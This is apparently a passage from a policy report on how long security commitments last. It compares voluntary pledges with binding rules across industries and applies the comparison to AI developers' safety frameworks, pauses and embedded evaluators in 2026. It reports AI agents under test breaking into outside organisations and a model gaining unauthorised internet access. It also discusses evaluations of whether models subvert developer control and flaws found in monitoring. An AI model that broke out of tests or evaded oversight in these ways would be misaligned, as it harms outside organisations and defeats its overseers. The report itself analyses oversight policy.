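The first two findings can both hold because threats and inspections affect a company at different times. A threat gives it a reason to sign a commitment, and signing may be enough to end the threat. Inspections continue afterwards, so a company that signed and did nothing still risks being caught. Short and Toffel also argue that the choice of enforcement tool can strengthen or undermine a company's sense that it ought to comply. Managers may defend a practice when it becomes inconvenient if they chose it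 themselves, but do the minimum if they adopted it under threat.

The result does not contradict Maxwell and colleagues, whose model is about how much companies do in total. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 companies sign a pledge without any threat, and 16 of them (80%) carry it out. Under a threat, 70 sign and 35 (50%) carry it out. The threat lowers the rate of follow-through but more than doubles the number of companies with the practice. It also raises the number that sign without following through from 4 to 35, which a government that counts signatures would miss.

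Close enforcement can also lead companies to do more than the law requires. Shimshack and Ward (2007) found that many plants already below their legal pollution limits cut their discharges further when regulators issued fines, even to other plants. But this kind of pressure needs a law to enforce, and the 2023 White House commitments had no law behind them and no one to inspect the signatories. If those companies signed mainly to avoid legislation, Short and Toffel's findings give little reason to expect them to follow through.

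### Forestalling a law or preparing one

Critics of voluntary action worry that companies use it to avoid stricter demands. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, complained that companies had designed some of their environmental measures to pre-empt stricter public policies. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that the chemical company Union Carbide used its membership in Responsible Care as a reason to refuse more demanding practices.

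The public can benefit even when voluntary action forestalls a law. In the example above, when a campaign costs $20 million, the public gets $40 million of protection from level 4 without spending anything. If the industry had done nothing, a campaign would have brought an expected $40 million of protection, or $20 million after its cost. The industry also gains, because it pays $24 million instead of an expected $30 million. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, whenever voluntary action prevents a campaign, both companies and consumers are better off than if the campaign had gone ahead.

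But the public can save the cost of a campaign and still end up less safe than if the campaign had gone ahead. When the campaign costs $30 million, the industry forestalls it by adopting level 2, whereas a campaign would have produced level 4 on average. The public is still better off overall because it saves the $30 million. People abroad who could suffer from a theft of model weights would never have paid for the campaign, so they lose protection and save nothing. Maxwell and colleagues similarly conclude that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that voluntary action can end up even further from the ideal.

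The bargain also depends on the companies keeping their side. If the industry drops to level 0 after the campaigners disband, the public has neither the voluntary protection nor the law, and reviving the campaign would mean paying to organise it again.

The main reply, from Wildeford, is that voluntary commitments are often an early stage of regulation. Airlines, for example, first adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the basis of federal rules. He expects AI to follow a similar path, from individual companies' policies to joint commitments with governments, then to common practice and finally to law.

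Wildeford is less sure that there will be enough time with AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Older industries could also learn from disasters. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from. Turning voluntary commitments into law also depends on continued attention from governments and the public. Without that attention, a company can abandon its commitment before the law is passed.

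### The dispute over AI safety frameworks

Supporters of safety frameworks argued over voluntary commitments as a path to regulation in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause. An Anthropic employee who had helped METR develop the idea of frameworks in 2023 said that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted frameworks to push companies to work on safeguards, build agreement about the risks and test practices that regulation could later require. In his view, the voluntary practices would set a minimum for the law if political support was strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. Another defender said he had always been clear that the plan depended heavily on regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

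Critics remembered the promise differently. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that none had said this depended on rivals adopting similar policies. Others objected that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. The employee replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

The documents give each side some support. METR's original proposal described frameworks as a first step towards stricter rules and suggested an exception for developers whose rivals rushed ahead, so the link to regulation predates 2026. But a reader of Anthropic's policy could reasonably expect its central promise to hold even if no law followed.

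The critics' more serious charge is that frameworks displaced a campaign for direct limits on AI development. One critic estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved into plans built around testing and conditional commitments, though others in the field thought this too high. If he is right, people who might have lobbied for a law accepted a substitute that companies could withdraw, whereas Maxwell and colleagues assumed that companies would keep their side of the bargain. The defenders answer that politicians were even less willing to slow AI directly. Nobody can know what a campaign for direct limits would have achieved, but this answer weakens the charge considerably, because frameworks could not have forestalled a law that had no chance of passing.

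One participant pointed out that European and American regulation already covered developers' frameworks. The Anthropic employee agreed that requiring developers to have a framework was a large part of the most promising legislation, but said that no legislation had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Existing frameworks had therefore done more to help prepare laws that require a framework than laws that specify what it must contain.

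Legislators could also learn from them. According to the employee, Anthropic's policy led it to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. Its standard for weight security worked less well because staff read it in two ways, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other ambitious but not realistic. A law with the same wording would have caused the same confusion.

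He also observed that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do, and hoped that more measures that don't slow companies down would become law over time. This would preserve the easier measures, but the demanding ones that most need a law, such as defences against leading state-backed hackers, are the least likely to become law this way. A developer that expects its voluntary practices to become legal requirements also has a reason not to be the first to adopt a burdensome one.

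Several critics rejected the idea that a company must simply adapt to the political climate. They argued that Anthropic could help create support for regulation by telling the public plainly that competition was forcing it to give up safeguards. The employee thought that a company that paused alone to raise the alarm would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies lobby only to weaken the law, but a developer that wanted its costly practices to last could instead lobby for a law that also bound its rivals.

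## Public pressure and how long its effects last

Customers, employees and investors can punish a developer for weakening its security even when it no longer fears new laws, but only if they notice and still care.

| Channel | What these people can observe | What they can cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Contract terms, security certificates, breaches that affect them | Lost sales |
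| Employees | Many of the controls themselves | Resignations, leaks, harder recruiting |
| Investors | Financial filings, disclosed incidents | A lower share price, hostile votes |
| Press | Published promises, incidents, leaked documents | Embarrassment, and attention that other groups act on |
| Campaigners | The wording of promises, incidents | Protests, boycotts, lobbying |
| Authors of scorecards | Published policies, answers to questionnaires | A poor ranking beside rivals |

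Employees see more of a developer's practices than anyone else, and researchers who resign are hard to replace. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. The mechanism is also limited to security controls that recruits have heard of.

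Investors can push for or against stronger security, because they lose money if a thief takes the weights but also if a safeguard delays a product. Scorecards make companies easy to compare, but mostly on what they publish. The AI Safety Index reported in July 2026 that developers had weakened their pledges to pause, but its panel would probably have missed a control that lapsed without an announcement.

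### How campaigns work and how attention fades

The economist David Baron called contests between activists and companies "private politics", because the two sides settle them without a legislature or a court. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), Baron and Daniel Diermeier modelled a campaign as a demand, a threat of harm if the company refuses and a promised reward, such as praise, if it agrees. A company that weighs only money gives in when

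cost of the demand ≤ expected harm from the campaign + value of the reward

A company may also change its practices before any campaign begins, to make itself a less attractive target. But the inequality describes only the moment when a company concedes. After that, the company has a reason to keep its word only while the activists could restart the campaign, and they may have moved on to another target or run out of money.

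Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), described how public interest in a problem tends to rise and fall. At first only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and another problem takes its place. Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts only a minority, arises from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and isn't exciting in itself. The theft of model weights fits all three conditions. AI agents that break into real organisations are more exciting, so they may hold attention longer.

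A simple formula combines the two ideas. In the earlier example of a security control, the company's weights had lost value and it needed $40 million a year of outside pressure to keep the control. Suppose that just after an incident, dropping the control would carry a 60% chance of a public reaction costing $100 million, an expected loss of $60 million. If that chance halves every year, the pressure is strong enough for

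T = h × log₂(P / G)

where h is the time the pressure takes to halve, P is the expected loss at the start and G is the gap that pressure has to fill. With h at one year, P at $60 million and G at $40 million, T is about seven months. A reaction ten times as costly would still hold the control in place for less than four years. And if outsiders had only a one-in-four chance of noticing that the control had gone, the expected loss would start at $15 million and the company could drop the control immediately.

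A new incident starts another period of public attention. Downs also pointed out that the institutions and programmes created at the peak of interest almost always outlast it, so brief pressure can have a lasting effect if it produces an institution or programme that can continue without public attention.

### Emissions targets due in 2020

Corporate climate targets provide an unusually clear test because they have a number and a deadline. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with greenhouse gas reduction targets due in 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had met them.

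Only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets received press coverage for it. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to the missed targets in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. When the companies first announced the targets, however, media coverage had become more favourable and their environmental scores had improved.

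Most companies still met their targets, perhaps because managers expected a reaction to failure that didn't come. But some targets were probably easy, and lockdowns cut many companies' emissions in 2020. The lack of reaction is discouraging for AI security, because a missed emissions target is much easier to detect than a lapsed security control. A developer can also drop a promise without saying so, as the 320 companies did, and few security promises have a deadline that would prompt anyone to ask whether they were kept.

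### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. He added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

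The pledge seems to have affected Google's decisions at first. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But by the end of 2022 it was one of four companies sharing the successor contract. This did not necessarily break the pledge, whose wording had never ruled out cloud services for the military.

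Google removed the list in February 2025, after six years and eight months, citing competition and geopolitics. The employees' influence had also declined by then. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, and in 2024 it fired dozens who protested against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some staff criticised the removal, but Google did not restore the list.

Pressure from Google's employees produced a promise that lasted longer than most AI safety frameworks have existed. Outsiders can't tell as easily how long Google followed it in practice, because they don't know which contracts the company declined in the meantime. Google dropped it when military work had become more attractive and the employees who had demanded the promise had less leverage.

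### Factory safety in Bangladesh

The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in April 2013 killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands. Within months, the brands set up two rival safety programmes, each planned to last five years.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between brands, most of them European, and trade unions. It eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Inspectors published their findings, brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They did so twice in 2016, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. Fewer than 30 companies, including Walmart and Gap, joined the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also inspected factories and suspended those that refused to make repairs, but the companies led it,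 and no union could enforce its terms.

By 2018, both programmes reported that their factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. This is evidence against the claim that only enforceable promises work. Pressure after such a large disaster may have been enough to keep repairs going for five years, or the Alliance may have kept pace because reporters and unions could compare it with the Accord. The two programmes also covered different brands and factories, so their results don't isolate the effect of the contract.

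The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018, and some of its members set up a smaller successor. Many Accord brands instead signed further binding agreements in 2018 and 2021, the second of which later expanded to Pakistan. In 2020, a Bangladeshi body that includes factory owners took over the Accord's inspections, and unions feared that it would be less independent.

The right to arbitration can't fully explain why the Accord lasted longer, because no brand had to sign again. But the contract also gave the unions a permanent role, and they had reasons to campaign for renewal long after most of the public had forgotten Rana Plaza. As this report uses the terms, the Accord was neither regulation nor a self-commitment, because no public authority backed it and no brand could change it alone. AI developers have signed no similar agreement that would let an outside party take them to arbitration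 over their security.

### Late safety documents

Public criticism has sometimes led AI developers to publish overdue documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. It published one about three weeks later, after researchers and the press complained, but critics objected that it contained few details. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

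Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final version in August, after researchers at rival companies had also criticised it for releasing its model Grok 4 without a safety report.

Pressure is a plausible cause in both cases, because each critic could name a missing document. But Google might have published its card anyway when the model left its experimental phase, and xAI had agreed at the end of July to follow the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI. Even if criticism sped up publication, it concerned documents whose absence anyone could check online. It gave neither company a reason to change a control that the documents left out.

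### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported on July 30 that its models had entered three organisations. Meta followed in August and Google in September.

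The developers responded by pausing training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Anthropic had paused some of its own training by the end of the month, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1 after tightening security and barring internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

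The most ambitious promise was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify a company's safety practices and report incidents. Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 that his company would do the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity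 non-profit, does narrowly defined work and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its version on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work.

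These terms fall well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can hold substantive conversations only with pre-approved employees unless it involves OpenAI first. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

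OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), so the lack of standards isn't only an excuse. But Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the stronger September pledge. He still welcomed the pilot and thought the four organisations were well chosen.

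### What remained in December

| Measure | Began | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | August | Over before the September incident |
| OpenAI's second training pause | September | Ended October 1 |
| OpenAI's bar on internet access during training | By October 1 | In force when OpenAI described it in October; no later outside confirmation |
| Anthropic's pause of some training | August | Temporary, lasting several weeks |
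| METR's access at Anthropic | October | In place, with some exclusions |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | November | In place as a pilot, narrower than the pledge |
| Anthropic's hold on some general releases | Autumn | In place until it improves its filters against misuse |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Autumn | In place until at least January 2027 |

The pauses were temporary from the start, so the companies did not break a promise by ending them. The pauses' lasting value depends on what the companies changed before they resumed. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. Those repairs are likely to last, while a bar on internet access is easier to reverse.

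In December, it was too early to call any of these measures durable. Those still in force had lasted two months at most, and the conditions behind them had hardly changed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections. OpenAI's evaluator promise is more informative, because the company produced a weaker version after only nine weeks, while public attention was still high. This will be a clear case of dilution unless later phases widen the access, in which case it will look like a slow start.

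### Pressure, alarm and investigation

The companies were under at least three pressures at once: public criticism, their own alarm at what their models had done, and official investigations. The order of events makes it possible to distinguish their effects in a few cases.

Alarm appears to have prompted OpenAI's second pause. The pause began on September 20, several days before the press reported the incident that caused it, so criticism of that incident can't have been the reason. But the company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and managers who expected another scandal would have acted just as quickly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company didn't know whether rivals were following comparable standards. The pause lasted 11 days, which is little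 evidence of whether OpenAI would accept that disadvantage for a year.

Google's disclosure is the clearest effect of the press. Its model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google made this public in September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired. Nothing about the episode suggests that the inquiry changed Google's security. Google's actions between discovering the intrusions and receiving the newspaper's questions would be the best available evidence of how a developer responds to an alarming discovery without public pressure.

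Publicity may have helped shape the terms of METR's access at Anthropic, but so may ordinary bargaining with an evaluator whose reputation Anthropic needed. Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR publicly proposed its own conditions the day before the announcement. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

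The cause of OpenAI's evaluator pilot is even harder to identify. Altman made the pledge in response to Anthropic's, while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. The White House accord then added a promise of independent assessment, and California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced the pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, whereas Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. No law required the pilot, but refusing one would have looked terrible, so both can be right. Official action and public opinion also influence each other, because officials respond to voters and official investigations produce news.

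Anthropic's delay in training its next model looks more like self-interest or conviction than a response to public pressure. The delay was partly meant to protect Anthropic's model weights, but the public was alarmed about agents escaping from tests, and none of the incidents on KTVU's list was a theft of weights. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the share prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 had already disclosed, among the risks to investors, a delay of more than a month to protect the weights. The decision therefore came at least five weeks before the essay that made headlines.

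Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the shares were up 8% on the day of the essay. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise can't show that investors valued the delay. It does suggest that the six-week delay was not a serious financial sacrifice.

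### Promises and breaches are visible, controls seldom are

The public can use measured emissions to press companies on pollution, and published inspections to press clothing brands. In AI security, outsiders can read a company's promises and sometimes learn when it fails, but they seldom see whether a control is running on an ordinary day.

A year without a known breach could mean that the controls worked, that nobody attacked, or that an attacker succeeded without anyone noticing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion. Theft of model weights is less likely to become known, so public pressure, like shared reputation, will do more to secure test environments than to protect weights. Pressure will also usually come after the damage has been done.

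Even a widely reported promise can be hard to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blog accepts that the schedule changed because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so its trust in a voluntary measure rests partly on securities law. Some reporters also misread the promise. Johnson wrote that the six-week delay applied to the model's public release, but Anthropic had postponed the start of training and was holding back some releases separately. Reporters who confuse these two commitments are unlikely to notice if the company breaks one of them.

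Publishing everything about a company's security controls would help attackers and reveal trade secrets, as Anthropic notes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but secrecy would also hide a lapsed defence. Embedded evaluators are meant to inspect the controls and tell the public what they conclude.

Their first results show how much still depends on the company's consent. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a trial review that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. It also says the evaluators had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. METR published a risk assessment of Anthropic in November, but Tech Trenches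 reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The developers also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew them. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism, especially if the company is paying. Secure funding and a fixed term would reduce that risk, as would a right to announce publicly when access ends. Ending an evaluator's access would then be a visible event that customers, employees and reporters could react to, unlike quietly relaxing two-party authorisation.

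## Compulsory rules in other industries: what they changed and how they ended

Embedded evaluators can stay inside an AI developer only as long as the developer lets them. A legal requirement doesn't depend on the developer's consent, so it should outlast the developer's interest in the practice. Britain requires manufacturers of connected household devices to accept reports of security flaws, and the United States imposed security rules on chemical plants and telephone networks. As with AI, the danger in each case comes from deliberate attackers, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company. The British law is still in force, but both American rules have ended.

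### British rules for connected devices

Security researchers regularly find flaws in products such as smart locks and health monitors. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells them how to report a flaw to the manufacturer. Under the accepted practice, the manufacturer acknowledges the report within a day or two and usually fixes the flaw within 30 to 90 days. The researcher and the manufacturer make the flaw public only after it is fixed.

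The British government asked manufacturers to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies in a voluntary code of practice in 2018. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required them for consumer devices sold in the UK. Manufacturers must also tell researchers roughly how long a response will take, and retailers share responsibility for the products they stock.

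*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) presents the eighth round of an annual survey that covers both periods. The survey checks whether manufacturers of popular devices around the world give researchers a way to report flaws. In 2025, 199 of 491 manufacturers did.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
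|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers with a policy | 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The earlier trend, rather than the law, could explain the jump in 2024. Between 2018 and 2022 the share rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year. Three more years at that pace would have brought it to about 40% in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure. The 2022 edition of the survey contained nearly the same forecast.

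However, the researchers greatly expanded their sample in 2023, which is why the share fell that year. On the larger sample, the share rose by 8.3 points a year between 2023 and 2025, nearly twice the earlier pace. The law's effect on the overall figure could therefore be anything from very small to nearly doubling the pace of adoption. Manufacturers also had long warning of the British requirements, on which the survey has based a test since 2020, so some of the earlier rise may have been a response to the threat of regulation.

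The evidence is clearer for response times, which the British law specifically covers. The share of manufacturers with a policy that also gave timelines more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 21%, and reached 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies cite the Act.

Panesar and colleagues also checked the manufacturers of popular devices at large retailers:

| Retailers in | Manufacturers with a policy, 2024 | Manufacturers with a policy, 2025 |
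|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Continental Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The share of manufacturers with a policy rose most in the United States, where the British law doesn't apply. The law may have caused part of that rise, because a global manufacturer that writes a policy for Britain has it everywhere. Another part probably came from a change of method. The researchers counted 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but at most 15 at each retailer in 2025, which left out less popular manufacturers that are less likely to have a policy. No British sample exceeded 15 in either year, so the 13-point rise there is more reliable.

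At three British chains (Currys, John Lewis and Argos), all 15 manufacturers in the 2025 sample had a policy, compared with 9 of 15 at Amazon UK. A chain that picks its own stock can refuse a supplier, much as chemical manufacturers could drop a distributor that failed its audit. Refusing suppliers is harder for an online marketplace with a vast number of listings.

Manufacturers of connected equipment for businesses did even better, although the British law covers only consumer products. Of the 48 that the survey tracks separately, 44 had a policy. Business customers probably ask about security before they buy, because a flaw could let an attacker into their own networks. The comparison is limited because the researchers chose the 48 companies and added none in 2025, but it suggests that customers who are themselves at risk can achieve as much as a law by demanding security.

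The survey also gives a rough measure of how long policies last. Of the 163 manufacturers with a policy in 2024, five no longer had one in 2025, a loss of about 3%. If that rate continued, about 86% would still have a policy after five years. One of the five was Tefal, whose product manuals still gave the policy's web address after the page had stopped working. The page probably stopped working because Tefal's parent company had reorganised its website, so this was probably neglect rather than a decision to withdraw the policy. The survey's data are public, so researchers could calculate the same rate for the years before the law and directly test whether policies lasted longer once they became compulsory.

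Manufacturers that joined the sample in 2025 were less likely to have a policy (16 of 68, or 24%) than those that remained from the year before (183 of 423, or 43%). If nobody checks new companies, the law could influence a smaller share of manufacturers, just as INPO might cover less of the nuclear industry if start-ups don't join.

### Weak enforcement and compliance on paper

In 11 of the 81 cases at British retailers, the manufacturer had no policy. These look like breaches of the device security law, which the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is responsible for enforcing. OPSS lists five enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026, but they all concerned fire or choking risks and none was taken under this law.

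The regulator may have resolved other cases without publishing them, and six months is a short period. But a penalty deters other manufacturers only if they hear about it, and a company that sees no enforcement has little reason to fear even a very large maximum fine.

A manufacturer can also meet the requirement without achieving its purpose. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, passes the survey's full test because it has a policy with timelines. But on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many companies, it responded to only 11% of reports within the recommended times. Weber, a barbecue maker that also passes, did so for 33%. These rates are low for manufacturers that count as fully compliant, although complicated flaws can take a long time to fix and nobody outside the companies knows what the reports contained.

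Qardio, a maker of heart and blood pressure monitors, also passed, although it appears to have stopped shipping products in late 2024. Its website was still online when the researchers checked.

Panesar and colleagues suspect that some manufacturers are only trying to meet the legal requirement. Weber and the audio company Devialet seem to have written their policies because of legislation. The researchers found that these new policies are often in the legal section of a website or can be found only through a search engine. Such a policy would satisfy an inspector, but a security researcher with an urgent flaw to report might never find it.

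Even a well-publicised policy depends on staff who understand it. In 2018 a researcher used City of York Council's advertised reporting scheme to warn that the council's waste collection app exposed other users' personal data. The council reported the researcher to the police, who found no offence.

Some laws require little more than paperwork from the start. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe the Toxics Use Reduction Act, which Massachusetts passed in 1989. A cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic waste, had strengthened a campaign to ban or phase out many chemicals. To avoid bans, industry negotiated with the campaigners and accepted a law that required planning instead. Companies must study how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan to use less of them and have a state-authorised planner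 certify it. They don't have to follow the plan or reach any target.

By 2006, 14 states had similar laws, which require companies to plan reductions in chemicals but not to carry them out. This approach is reasonable because managers know their own plants better than officials do, and a compulsory study may uncover savings that they then pursue for their own benefit. A university laboratory and a paint factory also need different safeguards, which a uniform rule could not easily specify. But although the duty to plan may last for decades, a company that finds no savings can ignore its plan, and one that does reduce its use of chemicals can stop when the reduction no longer saves money.

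The technical standards that accompany a law can also weaken it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will fully apply in December 2027, with fines or removal from the market for companies that do not comply. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft standard under which an ordinary customer service address could count as a channel for reporting flaws, an approach they say has been disastrous for researchers in the past. The draft also calls for someone to coordinate the handling of flaws, but only "where appropriate", so a manufacturer could decide that it needs no coordinator. This kind of weakening is easy to miss because, although legislators debated the Act in public, the researchers struggled even to find the draft standard.

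### The chemical security programme that expired

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required American plants with dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorism. Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan for its site. Unlike the Massachusetts law, CFATS also required the plant to carry out its plan, and federal inspectors checked the result.

Congress had given the programme only temporary authority. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the Senate failed to take up the bill on July 26, shortly before its recess. The authority expired two days later. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the lapse largely to one senator and reports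 that the programme has not returned.

Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* reports that the American Chemistry Council, the association behind Responsible Care, called for Congress to reinstate the programme. The companies had not lobbied to end it. The association cited a government finding that plants had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the rules. That figure has no comparison group, and some plants would have improved anyway. But the association's support shows that an industry can come to prefer a rule once its members have paid to comply with it.

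The day the programme expired, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost its power to inspect chemical plants or make them follow their security plans, so a legal duty became a self-commitment. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* states that the agency now "encourages facilities to maintain security measures" and offers voluntary help through its ChemLock scheme.

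Four months later, Murray (2023) estimated the effects in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. The agency had been making about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found a security gap. At that rate, inspectors would have found at least 210 gaps over the four months. Plants had also been submitting about 9,000 names a month for checks against the government's terrorist watchlist, so they had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without those checks. The agency estimated that at least 200 further sites had acquired dangerous chemicals without entering the programme.

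Murray led the chemical security team and was urging Congress to restore its authority, so she had a reason to stress the danger. Her claim that the checks would probably have caught a suspected terrorist during those four months is doubtful. The programme had identified a little over ten people with possible ties to terrorism in its lifetime. It was likely to find another in any given four months only if it had been finding one every few months.

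Her estimates also measure what the agency stopped doing, not whether any plant removed a fence or dismissed a guard. Plants had already paid for their fences and cameras, so many of those probably stayed. The watchlist checks ended at once because only the government could carry them out. It is unknown whether plants kept up other measures, such as guard patrols and staff training. When the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals ended, a separate law still made factories report their emissions, so researchers could track them for years. The chemical security inspections were both the enforcement and the main source of evidence, so ending them removed both.

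Another weakness of the programme was that a temporary law can lose some of its effect well before it expires. A company that expects a rule to expire soon has less reason to start a control that takes three years to build. Murray points out that companies could plan their security budgets years ahead if they expected the rules to continue, which is why her agency favoured long extensions.

### The telecom ruling that lasted ten months

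In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. The hackers had used publicly known weaknesses that the companies could have fixed. On January 15, 2025, five days before a change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission responded with a ruling that took effect immediately.

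The ruling relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telephone companies to make lawful wiretaps possible. Section 105 requires a company to ensure that interception within its switching premises happens only with proper authorisation. The commission reasoned that a company must therefore prevent all unauthorised interception, including by foreign hackers. It added that companies were unlikely to manage this without basic measures such as multifactor authentication, stronger passwords and fixes for known flaws. A companion proposal would have required a much wider group, from broadcasters to satellite operators, to write and carry out plans for managing security risks.

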